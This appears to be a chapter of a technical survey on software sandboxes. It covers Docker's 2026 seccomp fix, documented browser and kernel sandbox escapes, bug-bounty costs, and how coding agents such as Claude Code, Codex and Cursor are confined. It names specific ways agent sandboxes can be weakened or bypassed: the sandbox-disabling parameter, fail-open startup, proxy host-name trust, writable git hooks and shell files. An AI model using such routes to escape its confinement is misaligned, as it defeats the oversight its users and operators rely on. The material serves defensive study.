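In spring 2026, an old excess permission in Docker's profile became dangerous. Researchers found a bug in the Linux kernel that a program could reach through one kind of socket, which gives access to the kernel's encryption functions. Docker (2026) described what its developers did about it, which went as follows:

1. **From about 2017 to April 2026.** Linux kernels contained the bug, and Docker's default profile let containers create this kind of socket.
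2. **29 April 2026.** Researchers disclosed the bug. A working attack became public before many Linux distributions had a fix ready. For several days, Docker's developers were among the few who could give users any protection without a new kernel.
3. **Version 29.4.2.** Docker's developers changed the profile to refuse the affected kind of socket. They also blocked an older system call, `socketcall`, that programs can use for the same purpose.
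4. **After that release.** Many 32-bit programs in containers lost their network connections. They included programs that used older versions of glibc, programs written in the language Go, and the game tools Wine and SteamCMD.
5. **Version 29.4.3.** The developers allowed `socketcall` again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security modules, to refuse the affected socket.
6. **27 May 2026.** Docker published its account. Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 had kernel fixes by then, and Ubuntu did not.

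The developers had to block `socketcall` completely because it handles every socket operation and passes the details, including the kind of socket, through a pointer that the filter cannot follow. They knew that Linux had offered 32-bit programs a direct alternative since version 4.3 and assumed that most programs had switched to it, but Go programs and older glibc versions still used `socketcall`.

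Affected users could have restored `socketcall` with a custom profile, but this would have reopened a route to the kernel bug in those containers. Users don't face that choice with the security modules, which act later, when the kernel is about to create the socket, regardless of which system call the program used.

However, the new rules don't protect every host. The AppArmor rule is part of Docker's default AppArmor profile, so it protects systems that use AppArmor, such as Ubuntu and Debian. On Fedora and Red Hat's systems, an administrator can load the SELinux rules, but they take effect only if Docker runs with its SELinux option enabled. A machine with neither module has only the filter on `socket`, which Docker's developers kept, and needs the kernel update for full protection.

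Docker attributes all of the breakage to the ban on `socketcall` and none to blocking the affected socket. Hardly any containers seem to have needed that socket, although the profile had allowed it for as long as the bug existed. Shorter lists like those Wan and colleagues recorded would not have protected most networked containers from the bug, because those containers need `socket` and the lists allowed it with any argument.

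Removing the permission earlier would have required someone to notice it and argue for a change with no known benefit and an unknown risk of complaints. After the disclosure, the benefit was obvious, but the developers had to act within days and could not find out in advance who still relied on `socketcall`. Despite the reversal, the table in Docker's documentation still lists `socketcall` among the calls that the default profile denies.

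## How were sandboxes escaped, and at what cost to the attacker?

A confined program can escape when the filter permits a request that the kernel then mishandles, as with the kernel bug that Docker's developers hurried to block in spring 2026. Attackers have also used newer interfaces that filters cannot inspect, sent deceptive requests to brokers and other trusted helpers, and exploited unsandboxed code. Many real attacks combine several flaws, because each flaw gets the attacker only part of the way out.

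### A kernel bug behind a permitted call

In 2025, attackers targeted Android phones through Chrome by exploiting three flaws in sequence. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review of zero-days, describes the attack. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is public. One flaw let the attackers run code in a renderer. Another, in the software for a common type of graphics chip, let them into Chrome's graphics process. The last was in the part of the Linux kernel that measures how much processor time a program uses.

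Android lets apps use those timers, so no allowlist stopped the final step. A filter can rarely distinguish such an attack from normal use, because the call is legitimate and the kernel mishandles it. Refusing unneeded calls helps when a flaw is in a rarely used part of the kernel, but not when attackers can reach the flaw through a call as common as `write`, as with one of the flaws Rossi and colleagues tested.

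### An interface the filter cannot inspect

Docker's filter blocks `io_uring`, an input and output interface that Linux gained in 2019. A program puts requests, such as opening a file or sending data, in a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. A seccomp filter can check the calls that set up and run the queue but not the requests in it, so it must allow or block `io_uring` as a whole, as with `clone3`. If an allowlist omits `openat` but permits `io_uring`, the program can still open files.

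`io_uring` also added a large amount of new kernel code, and new code has bugs. The best evidence of how much this helped attackers comes from a Google reward programme, which began paying for attacks on the Linux kernel in 2020. Google (2021) explained the procedure:

1. A researcher connects to a test cluster that Google runs with Kubernetes.
2. The researcher uses a flaw to gain administrator rights and reads a secret text, called a flag.
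3. The researcher sends Google the flag as proof, with a checksum of the attack program. The checksum later shows that the program existed at that time, without revealing how it works.
4. If the flaw is new, the researcher reports it to the kernel's developers.

Google had hardened the cluster's operating system, so the easiest techniques did not work there. At first the rewards attracted too few people. In November 2021, Google raised them to between $31,337 and $50,337. Over the next three months, it received nine submissions and paid more than $175,000. Vela (2022) explained that Google had to match researchers' expectations to get their attention, and announced a new maximum of $91,337. In August 2022, the maximum rose to $133,337.

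*Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, June 2023) reports that Google had paid $1.8 million since the programme began, or about $43,000 per exploit if the 42 account for all the money. In the past year, 60% of submissions had exploited `io_uring`, and Google had paid around $1 million for `io_uring` exploits. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences against the most common techniques used `io_uring`.

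Google then disabled `io_uring` in ChromeOS and on its production servers. On Android, a seccomp filter blocked apps from using it, and Google planned to limit it to a few system processes. Google was still considering turning it off by default in one of its Kubernetes services. Koczka acknowledged that `io_uring`'s developers fixed flaws promptly and thoroughly, but Google considered the interface safe only for trusted components.

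A filter that refused `io_uring`'s three system calls would have blocked well over half of that year's attacks, but it would have slowed input and output for some programs. `io_uring` may have contained less than 60% of the kernel's exploitable bugs, because researchers had good reason to look where others had just been paid, and the interface was also new to them.

Google renamed the programme kernelCTF in 2023 and moved its focus to the latest stable kernel. It doesn't appear to have published a new total for kernel exploits since then. The programme's rules show what Google considers hard. Under the rules written when Linux 6.1 was the main target, Google disabled `io_uring` on that target and offered a base reward of $21,337, plus $20,000 if the exploit worked without user namespaces, which Ubuntu restricts. On a separate target that still had `io_uring`, an exploit that used `io_uring`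 or user namespaces earned $10,500, half the reward for one that used neither.

In 2024, Google added a reward programme for escapes from virtual machines, which give confined code its own kernel and a much narrower connection to the host's kernel. Google (2024) set the reward for a full escape at $250,000. Two years later, it paid that amount for a flaw in KVM, Linux's built-in virtual-machine system, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The flaw, found by researcher Hyunwoo Kim, dated from August 2010. Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*, called the attack the first publicly documented one of its kind to work on both Intel and AMD processors.

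### A flaw in the broker or another trusted helper

An attacker who can deceive the broker may not need a kernel bug. Attackers escaped Chrome's sandbox on Windows this way in 2025. Windows programs refer to open files, processes and other objects by numbers called handles, and a few reserved numbers have special meanings. Charrier and colleagues explain that Chrome's code for passing messages between processes did not check properly for one of these reserved numbers. A compromised renderer could obtain handles it should not have had and use them to run code in a more privileged process.

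This was a logic error, which Rust does not prevent. *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, a conference talk by Chrome engineer Gough, covers two such errors that an attacker used on Windows. His team, which had introduced the errors but not discovered them, fixed both and then looked for related weaknesses. Gough expects logic errors to remain after Chrome's developers have fixed all the memory errors.

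The helper can also belong to the operating system. Android apps routinely send messages to system services, for example to display a notification, and in 2025 Chrome's renderers could reach one of those services. A flaw in how the service unpacked messages let attackers run code with system-level rights. Charrier and colleagues had seen attackers use older flaws of the same type to escape Chrome's sandbox the same way.

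Adding layers of confinement usually means adding helper programs. ChromeOS, for example, runs some software in virtual machines, and a trusted program starts them and decides which host files they may use. *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (Menezes, 2026) lists vulnerabilities fixed in an update of 18 November, including two virtual-machine escapes, a way around the trusted program's check on file locations, and a flaw that could expose any file on the host.

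### A missing restriction

Some attackers did not have to escape a sandbox because the code they exploited ran outside one. Samsung phones have a system service that scans the user's pictures to provide AI features. The service read them inside its own process, using Samsung's C++ image library. Between July 2024 and February 2025, somebody uploaded several suspicious pictures to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware. Charrier and colleagues found that these files exploited a bug in the library, and the file names suggested that the pictures had arrived over WhatsApp.

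The design broke what security engineers call the Rule of Two, which says that a program should not process untrusted data, use a language that allows memory errors, and run without a sandbox all at once. One bug therefore gave the attackers access to everything the service could reach, which meant all the pictures and videos on the phone, and they met no significant obstacles after that.

The attack on Samsung's service needed only one flaw, compared with three for the attack on Android timers. The Samsung attackers gained less because the service did not control the whole phone, but a person's photographs may be enough for surveillance. The fix for a missing restriction is also unusually clear. Samsung could run the image library in a separate process with no access to the picture collection, as Chromium has done with its image decoders since 2008.

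### Chrome flaws in real attacks

Google announces when it fixes a Chrome flaw that attackers have already used. It fixed eight such flaws in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026*, lists the next year's cases up to September, and Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, adds one from November. By component, the eight for 2026 are:

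| Component | Flaws | Month of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| V8, which runs JavaScript | 4 | March, June and September (two) |
| Skia and Dawn, which handle graphics | 2 | March and April |
| CSS, which controls how a page looks | 1 | February |
| XML, a data format | 1 | November |

At least three of these flaws, the CSS flaw and the two September ones, let an attacker run code only inside the sandbox, according to published descriptions. The other two V8 flaws and the XML flaw are in code that normally runs in a renderer, so six of the eight were probably limited in this way. An attacker using one of those six would have needed another flaw to reach the user's files. Google did not publish details of the September attacks, so it is unclear whether the attackers had another flaw or wanted only the data available in the renderer.

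Charrier and colleagues describe five sandbox escapes from 2025. Three went through graphics software, which Chromium's developers have long found hard to confine. The other two used the Windows handle flaw and the Android service flaw. Unlike some escapes from 2021 and 2023, none of the five would have worked on every system that Chrome supports. An attacker with several targets may now need a different escape for each operating system and, for some phones, for each type of graphics chip.

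Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days across all products in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022, and operating systems for 44%. They conclude that browser hardening is working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding. Their total for all browsers is at most eight, no more than the number usually given for Chrome alone. Organisations evidently classify some flaws differently, so a change of one or two from year to year means little.

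### Biases in the counts

These statistics include an attack only if somebody notices it, works out which flaw it used and publishes the result, so attacks by the most careful attackers are the most likely to be missing. Counts of zero-days also leave out attacks that begin after a patch is available, even though users who have not updated are still exposed.

A rising count of exploited flaws can mean that more attacks became visible. Google (2022) attributed an earlier increase partly to browser makers starting to state publicly when attackers were using a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may soon have a similar effect. Since 11 September 2026, it has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, according to *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (Constantin, 2026). If the count is higher in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the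 increase comes from the new rule.

Better sandboxes can raise the zero-day count too. Google pointed out in 2022 that before 2015, when different sites shared a renderer, an attacker needed only one bug to steal a user's data from other sites. Doing so now takes several bugs, and each is counted separately. Charrier and colleagues saw this on phones, where the number of zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Several attacks used three or more bugs, and investigators recovered more complete sets than in earlier years, when they had often found only one bug from a set.

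Reward programmes have a different bias, because their submissions depend on where researchers chose to look. Once kernelCTF had disabled `io_uring` on its main target and halved the reward for using it elsewhere, researchers had much less reason to study it. A later fall in `io_uring` submissions would therefore be weak evidence that the code had improved. The programme also pays only for the first submission against each version of the main target, which discourages others from showing that a second flaw would also have worked.

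### What the rewards say about cost

The case against sandboxes is that they cannot guarantee containment, because researchers and attackers keep escaping them. They have escaped from containers, browsers and virtual machines, sometimes using bugs that were many years old.

The case for sandboxes is that escaping them has become expensive. Google's rising rewards for kernel exploits are weak evidence of this. The maximum went from about $50,000 to $133,000 in nine months, but the kernel did not become almost three times harder to attack in that time. Vela explained that Google needed to attract researchers, and a reward also reflects the sponsor's budget and how many people a flaw in the product could expose.

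Comparing rewards within one company at one time avoids much of that problem:

| What the researcher provides | Reward |
|---|---|
| A memory error in Chrome | $500 and up |
| The V8 flaws that Google fixed in September 2026 | $1,000 and $2,500 |
| A complete attack on Chrome, from web page to browser process | up to $250,000 |
| A full escape from a KVM virtual machine | $250,000 |

The base reward figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, which reports that some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were. The $1,000 figure comes from Security Affairs' *Google fixes the sixth actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026*. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports that Google offers a bonus of up to $250,128 for a complete attack that also defeats MiraclePtr, a protection against a common type of memory error.

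A complete attack can therefore earn at least 100 times as much as either of the September flaws, both of which attackers were already using. Part of the difference pays for work other than escaping the sandbox, since a researcher who reports a bug need only prove that it exists, while a complete attack must work reliably. Anyone can try for the larger sum, but people rarely collect it. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid $250,000 rewards for complete Chrome attacks that year, and a little over $3.7 million in Chrome rewards overall. That total would cover at most 14 such payments, with almost nothing left for the hundreds of smaller reports a browser receives.

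The number of flaws in an attack is better evidence than the price, because no sponsor sets that number. Attackers would not use three flaws if one were enough, and Charrier and colleagues report that some phone attackers added flaws as manufacturers improved their defences. Other attackers settled for the data in a single app or service, which they could reach with one flaw.

An attacker pays most of the costs of developing an attack only once, so high costs do not protect everyone equally. A company that has developed a complete attack can use it against many people until somebody discovers it. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies sell access to buyers who could not have developed an attack themselves. The sandbox still keeps out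 attackers with less money, and it makes each attack valuable enough that its owner has a reason to use it carefully.

### Flaws found with AI

Finding flaws has become much easier since early 2026. In Firefox 148, Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to find. Two releases later, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found 271, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The title uses "zero-day" loosely, for flaws that nobody had known about. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal browsing could trigger them. Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, but it fixed 423 in April 2026.

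Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the model receives one source-code file and instructions to find a flaw in it. The model then writes and runs a test, so Mozilla's engineers do not have to read reports of bugs that don't exist. When the model looks for a sandbox escape, it may also rewrite the part of Firefox that runs inside the sandbox. This imitates an attacker who has already taken over that part, and Mozilla's reward programme gives human researchers the same starting point.

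Mozilla published 12 of the reports as a sample, and five describe ways to cross a sandbox boundary. In one, a compromised content process could send the parent process a wallpaper image to decode. That was harmless unless the image decoder also had a bug, but it exposed the browser's most privileged part to the type of data that developers try to keep away from it. Random testing rarely finds errors like this, because nothing crashes. Mozilla pays up to $20,000 for a sandbox flaw, its highest reward, and one of its engineers said Mythos was finding more of them than human researchers did, according to TechCrunch's *How Anthropic's Mythos has rewritten Firefox's approach to cybersecurity*.

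Chrome's figures rose in the same way. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The pace has continued. Arntz's *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (2026) reports that an early December update fixed 229 flaws, 21 of them critical. Google has not said how many of these bugs would have let code out of the sandbox.

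When vulnerabilities become easier to find, both attackers and defenders benefit, but whoever acts faster benefits more. Chromium's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix as soon as developers add it, while the fix normally takes weeks to reach most users. Google now plans to release a new major version every two weeks and security updates every week, and is testing two security updates a week. Users then have to restart the browser to apply an update, and many put this off.

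Delays before a fix also matter. A researcher reported the first of September's V8 flaws on 4 August, and Google released the fix on 3 September. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by then. Google fixed November's XML flaw within four days of receiving an anonymous report.

So far, the sharp rise in known flaws has not led to a visible surge in attacks. Google had confirmed eight exploited Chrome flaws by 10 November 2026, the same number as in all of 2025. Every bias in the counts also affects this comparison, and attackers may take longer than defenders to adopt the new tools.

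Mozilla's logs contain more direct evidence on whether a sandbox can withstand a capable model. Researchers had earlier escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering templates that the parent process uses to create JavaScript objects. Mozilla's engineers froze the templates by default so that nothing could alter them, instead of fixing each case separately. The AI models searching for escapes in 2026 tried this route many times, and the frozen templates stopped them.

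## How do operating-system sandboxes confine AI agents today?

Sandboxes for coding agents use the same parts as browser sandboxes: namespaces and seccomp on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, and a trusted helper that handles the network. But Chromium's developers can test a renderer against its allowlist before each release, while a coding agent runs whatever compilers, installers and scripts a project needs.

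### One command in Claude Code

Suppose the agent that is fixing `auth.ts` finds that a test library is missing and requests the command `npm install`. Npm, the usual installer for JavaScript packages, has to write to the project's folder, contact a package registry and sometimes run scripts that come with the packages. If the user has turned the sandbox on and chosen to approve sandboxed commands automatically, the command proceeds roughly as follows, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* as of May 2026:

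1. Claude Code checks the command against the user's rules. A rule that forbids the command stops it here.
2. Claude Code starts npm inside the sandbox without asking the user. It uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.
3. Npm can write in the project's folder and its subfolders. It can read almost every file on the computer, except in certain forbidden folders.
4. Npm starts the packages' own scripts, which inherit the same limits. So does anything the scripts start.
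5. Npm tries to contact the registry. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the request goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside.
6. The proxy looks up the registry's name in the egress allowlist and, if it finds the name, makes the connection.

The proxy is a broker, like Chromium's browser process. Unlike a seccomp filter, it can check a destination by name.

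Claude Code's own seccomp filter is much narrower. In its July 2026 documentation, Anthropic lists it as an optional part of the Linux sandbox that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Some services behind these sockets have far more rights than the confined command. For example, access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the whole machine.

npm can read most of the disk, including the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The file limits alone don't keep these keys secret, so the proxy has to stop a malicious package from sending them out. Anthropic warns that the file and network limits depend on each other, because code that could change system files could also give itself network access.

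In Claude Code, a user can block reading in the home folder and then allow the project's folder again with an entry for "this folder". This works if both settings are in the project's settings file. In the user's personal settings file, "this folder" means Claude Code's own configuration folder, so the project stays unreadable.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Separate permission rules govern its tools for reading and editing files. According to Anthropic's comparison of sandboxing methods, MCP servers (which supply an agent with extra tools) and hooks (scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments) run directly on the user's machine. To confine these as well, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine.

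### After a refusal

If the registry isn't on the allowlist, the proxy blocks the connection and Claude Code prompts the user to refuse it, allow it once, or add the registry to the list permanently. Anthropic expects users to build up their lists this way as their tools request new hosts, much as Systrace's users did in its interactive mode. A company can turn off the prompt, so that the proxy refuses any host its administrators have not listed.

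When the sandbox blocks a file operation, the command usually fails. Claude Code then prompts the model to analyse the failure, and the model may request the command again with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. If the user approves, the command runs outside the sandbox. An administrator can disable this option, and then every command must run in the sandbox unless it is on a separate list of exceptions.

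Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) acknowledges that a process outside the sandbox decides, command by command, whether to enforce the restrictions, and that a deceptive instruction or a careless click can lead it to run something unconfined. A program under seccomp has no option to run commands outside its restrictions.

### Settings that weaken the sandbox

*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper from the security company NCC Group, points out that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it fails to start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can make Claude Code stop instead.

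Other settings exist because some tools don't work inside the sandbox:

| Setting | A reason to use it | The risk |
|---|---|---|
| `excludedCommands` | Docker does not work in the sandbox | The listed commands run with no sandbox |
| `allowWrite` | A tool keeps files outside the project | Code planted in a shell's start-up file, for example, can run later without a sandbox |
| `allowUnixSockets` | A command needs a local service | Docker's socket gives access to the whole machine |
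| `allowedDomains` with a broad entry such as `github.com` | The project's code is hosted there | Confined code may be able to send data out through the site |
| `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` | Claude Code already runs inside Docker | Isolation becomes considerably weaker |

The proxy relies on the host name that the confined program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so the program can sometimes use a permitted name to reach a site that isn't on the list. Anthropic suggests that users who need more protection install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

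Claude Code merges lists of writable folders, so they tend to grow. If a company permits one folder and an employee permits another, commands can write to both. Administrators can block additions to their list of readable folders, but Anthropic's documentation describes no equivalent for writable ones.

On Ubuntu 24.04, bubblewrap cannot create the namespaces it needs until the user adds an AppArmor profile. Anthropic provides one that gives bubblewrap the exemption Ubuntu's developers initially refused it.

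### The effect on permission prompts

*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) presents the sandbox partly as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. The Japanese version of the announcement, *権限プロンプトの先へ* (Anthropic, 2025), reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026 but did not say how many people or commands it covered, or over what period.

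Anthropic's figure measures the reduction in prompts to users, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. It may not apply elsewhere, because Anthropic's staff know the tool unusually well and a project that often needs new hosts would produce more prompts. Still, a reduction of that size is plausible, because most commands in a coding task only read files or write inside the project. Cursor has reported that its agents stop 40% less often with a sandbox than without one, but this counts interruptions rather than prompts, so the two figures can't show which product's sandbox is less intrusive.

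### Codex and Cursor

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, these commands can write only in the workspace (the project's folder and temporary folders) and have no network access. `npm install` would therefore need the user's approval to contact the registry.

Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's own settings. An agent that could write to `.git` could add hooks that would later run outside the sandbox, according to the developers of Zed, a code editor whose agent has a similar sandbox. Zed's agent may ask the user for extra permissions, but never for write access to `.git`.

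Codex also has a proxy with an egress allowlist, but the proxy is off by default. If a user turns on network access without the proxy, commands can contact any host. With the proxy on, the list starts empty, and an entry that denies a host overrides one that allows it.

The proxy also tries to block domain names that lead to the user's own computer or a private network. It looks up a name's address before allowing the connection, but OpenAI warns that this only reduces the risk, since the name can lead to a different address after the check. Janus had the same kind of race between checking a file name and using it.

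The cloud version of Codex changes permissions between setup and the agent's work. During setup, commands can use the network to install packages and can read any passwords and keys the user has supplied for it. Codex removes these secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access unless the user enables it. SysComb similarly gave each phase of a server its own list of allowed system calls. An agent's task is easier to divide into phases than a server's execution, because most of the downloading comes first.

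Cursor's developers decided against making their command allowlist much more detailed. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which announced the sandbox feature for version 2.0, they preferred to let commands run automatically in a sandbox with no network access. By May 2026, the default had become less strict, and Plaskett found that it included a list of trusted hosts and prompted the user about any others.

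| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes, on macOS |
| On macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| On Linux | bubblewrap, optional seccomp | bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp |
| Network in the sandbox | Allowlist, ask about other hosts | Off | Default allowlist, ask about other hosts |
| Writing outside the project | Blocked | Temporary folders only, otherwise ask | Ask |

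All three products let a command run outside the sandbox if the user approves it at the time or a list of exceptions allows it. Plaskett considers this path a promising target for security research.

The sandboxes also break in familiar ways. In May 2026, a Cursor forum post reported that the sandbox would not start with zsh, the default macOS shell, because zsh read hardware information that the sandbox's allowlist did not include. In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex's Linux sandbox as a combination of Landlock and seccomp. Version 0.115 replaced Landlock with bubblewrap, and Codex stopped supporting the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux.

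Codex may be unable to create its sandbox inside a Docker container because the container can block system calls that its sandboxing tool, bubblewrap, needs. In that case, OpenAI recommends relying on the container for isolation and running Codex with `danger-full-access`. A malicious project could then take anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, so OpenAI advises doing this only with trusted code.

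### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Under Bubblewrap and Seatbelt, an agent's commands still call the host kernel directly, which exposes the kernel's bugs to them. Sandbox builders can reduce that exposure by moving the sandbox boundary, and tracing a single `openat` call shows how the main designs differ.

When a program in a container calls `openat` to open a file, the call goes to the host's kernel, which also serves every other program on the machine. Namespaces and a filter can restrict the call, but any bug in the code that handles it is in the host's kernel.

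Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between a program and the host's kernel. The Sentry runs in user space as an ordinary program. When the confined program calls `openat`, the Sentry receives the call and does much of the work itself, using only a limited set of the host kernel's services. The drawback is incomplete compatibility, because the Sentry imitates only part of Linux. A program that tries to use `io_uring`, for example, gets the error for a system call that does not exist.

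A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, which lets it start quickly. The agent's code runs on its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles `openat`. Outside the virtual machine, a program called a virtual machine monitor, such as Amazon's Firecracker, simulates the disk and network card. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the monitor or in the host's support for virtual machines.

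Anthropic isolates code differently in each of its products. For claude.ai, Claude runs code inside gVisor on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses a lighter sandbox because most of its users are developers, who can judge a shell command. Cowork, an agent for general office work, uses a full virtual machine on the user's computer because its users often can't judge shell commands.

At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and left only the commands running inside. It also moved local MCP servers out because some of them had to work with other programs on the computer. Both changes gave up some confinement to keep the software working, though Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the control program minimal.

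Other companies have moved towards virtual machines. Docker's (2026) product for running coding agents puts them in microVMs, although the company became known for containers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-generated code on isolated machines, such as virtual machines.

Stronger sandboxes take longer to start. *Sandlock* gives approximate start-up times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. A server starts only once, but an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Keeping a single container or virtual machine running for the whole task avoids the repeated delay, but then every command shares the same permissions.

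### Five products on one server

Outsiders often find it hard to judge these products. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a comment on Anthropic's account, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran five products on one Linux server with their default settings and examined what each one exposed:

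| Product | Boundary | Seccomp filter on the host side | Risky features within reach, of 14 | Checks that revealed host details, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 84 calls allowed | 5 | 2 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 55 calls allowed | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | None | 11 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | On 32 of 33 threads | 12 | 1 |
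| Daytona | Container (runc) | None | 11 | 10 |

The filters restrict the program that forms the boundary, not the agent's code. Code inside E2B can make any system call its guest kernel offers. Firecracker itself is limited to 55 calls, which matters if an attacker takes it over and then tries to attack the host's kernel. For comparison, Docker's profile for ordinary containers unconditionally allows 361 calls.

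The 14 risky features are system calls, devices and special files that were involved in earlier attacks on kernels or containers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested whether code in the sandbox could reach them, not whether it could exploit them. The counts aren't directly comparable across designs, because in a microVM such as Arrakis most of these features belong to the guest kernel, while in Daytona they belong to the host. Daytona's 11 reachable features are therefore probably more serious than Arrakis's 12, though Arrakis lets confined code use virtual-machine functions that are unavailable in the other products.

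Daytona has no system-call filter because its developers chose to start every container with Docker's `Privileged` option, which switches off Docker's default seccomp and AppArmor profiles. Customers cannot restore these profiles without changing Daytona's source code. Removing the option would require wider changes, since other parts of the software rely on the privileges it grants.

A program that enforces a short list can still have bugs. Firecracker has the shortest known list of the five, but in the two years to May 2026 it had two published flaws that might help an attacker escape. Both were in its own code, one in a simulated device and the other in the helper that sets up its confinement. Neither publication demonstrated a complete takeover of the host. In the same period, runc, which starts Daytona's containers, had four escape flaws, Cloud Hypervisor had one and gVisor had none.

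Libkrun had no published flaws of any kind, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour. They found no academic study of it and no public programme of fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs), so probably few people have looked for flaws. Having a fuzzing test is also not enough if it isn't run. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written one for the component with the escape flaw, but their public automated checks only confirmed that it compiled. An outside reviewer found the flaw by hand.

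### Delays in adopting fixes

The largest differences between the products came from how quickly each one adopted new versions of the software it depends on. Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. This is less impressive than it sounds, because their maintainers wait to announce a flaw until the fix is ready. What happened next depended on the product:

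| Product | Version in use, May 2026 | Known fixes missing |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Current | None |
| Daytona | Current, through Docker | None |
| microsandbox | New version every one to three months | None published |
| E2B, on a customer's own servers | Unchanged for 399 days | At least one, available for 44 days or more |
| E2B, in its own cloud | Unknown | Unknown |
| Arrakis | Unchanged for more than 471 days | Two, available for at least 7 and 90 days |

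Andronchik and Lokhmakov give the delays as 0 to more than 471 days, but the larger number is the age of the Cloud Hypervisor version that Arrakis uses. Its users lacked an available security fix for much less time, about three months for the older of the two fixes. By then, Arrakis had missed 12 Cloud Hypervisor releases and had no automatic way to adopt them. The Electron programs that failed on Arch Linux had the same problem.

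gVisor's users were in the opposite position. Its developers released the fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before those flaws became public, so anyone who kept up with new releases already had them.

Daytona receives fixes promptly but prevents customers from adding protection, while Arrakis lets customers add protection but has an outdated monitor. Which problem is worse depends on whether the customer can update the monitor and on what the agent's code could reach after an escape. These results support the study's decision not to rank the products overall.

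Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not attack any of the products. They inferred from source code that customers could add certain protections, but did not check that the products would still work with them. They also assumed that one organisation runs the code on its own machines, so the results don't cover a cloud service that must keep hostile customers apart. Several findings depend on version numbers that a developer could quickly change.

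### Sandlock divides the decisions

All the products described so far apply limits set before the command starts, and prompt the user when those limits are too tight. But the right limits for an agent can change during one command. For example, npm needs the network to install packages, but the tests that run afterwards usually don't.

*Sandlock* divides sandbox rules by when the system can decide them. If a rule doesn't depend on anything the program does later, such as "write only in this folder", the kernel enforces it through Landlock or a seccomp filter. If the decision depends on details known only at the time of a system call, such as the address a program is trying to contact, the kernel pauses the program and passes the call to a supervisor. The supervisor can also run a short script written by the agent's developer. For example, the script can withdraw network access for the rest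 of the run when the test program starts.

A supervisor outside the kernel brings back the races that Garfinkel described. For network calls, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't substitute another address after the check. Before reading a new command's arguments, the supervisor freezes every process that could change them. If it can't do that, it refuses the call.

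Sandlock looks up the address of each permitted host once, at the start, and uses only that address from then on. This removes the race that Codex's proxy only reduces, but it also means that a rule can't cover every host under one domain.

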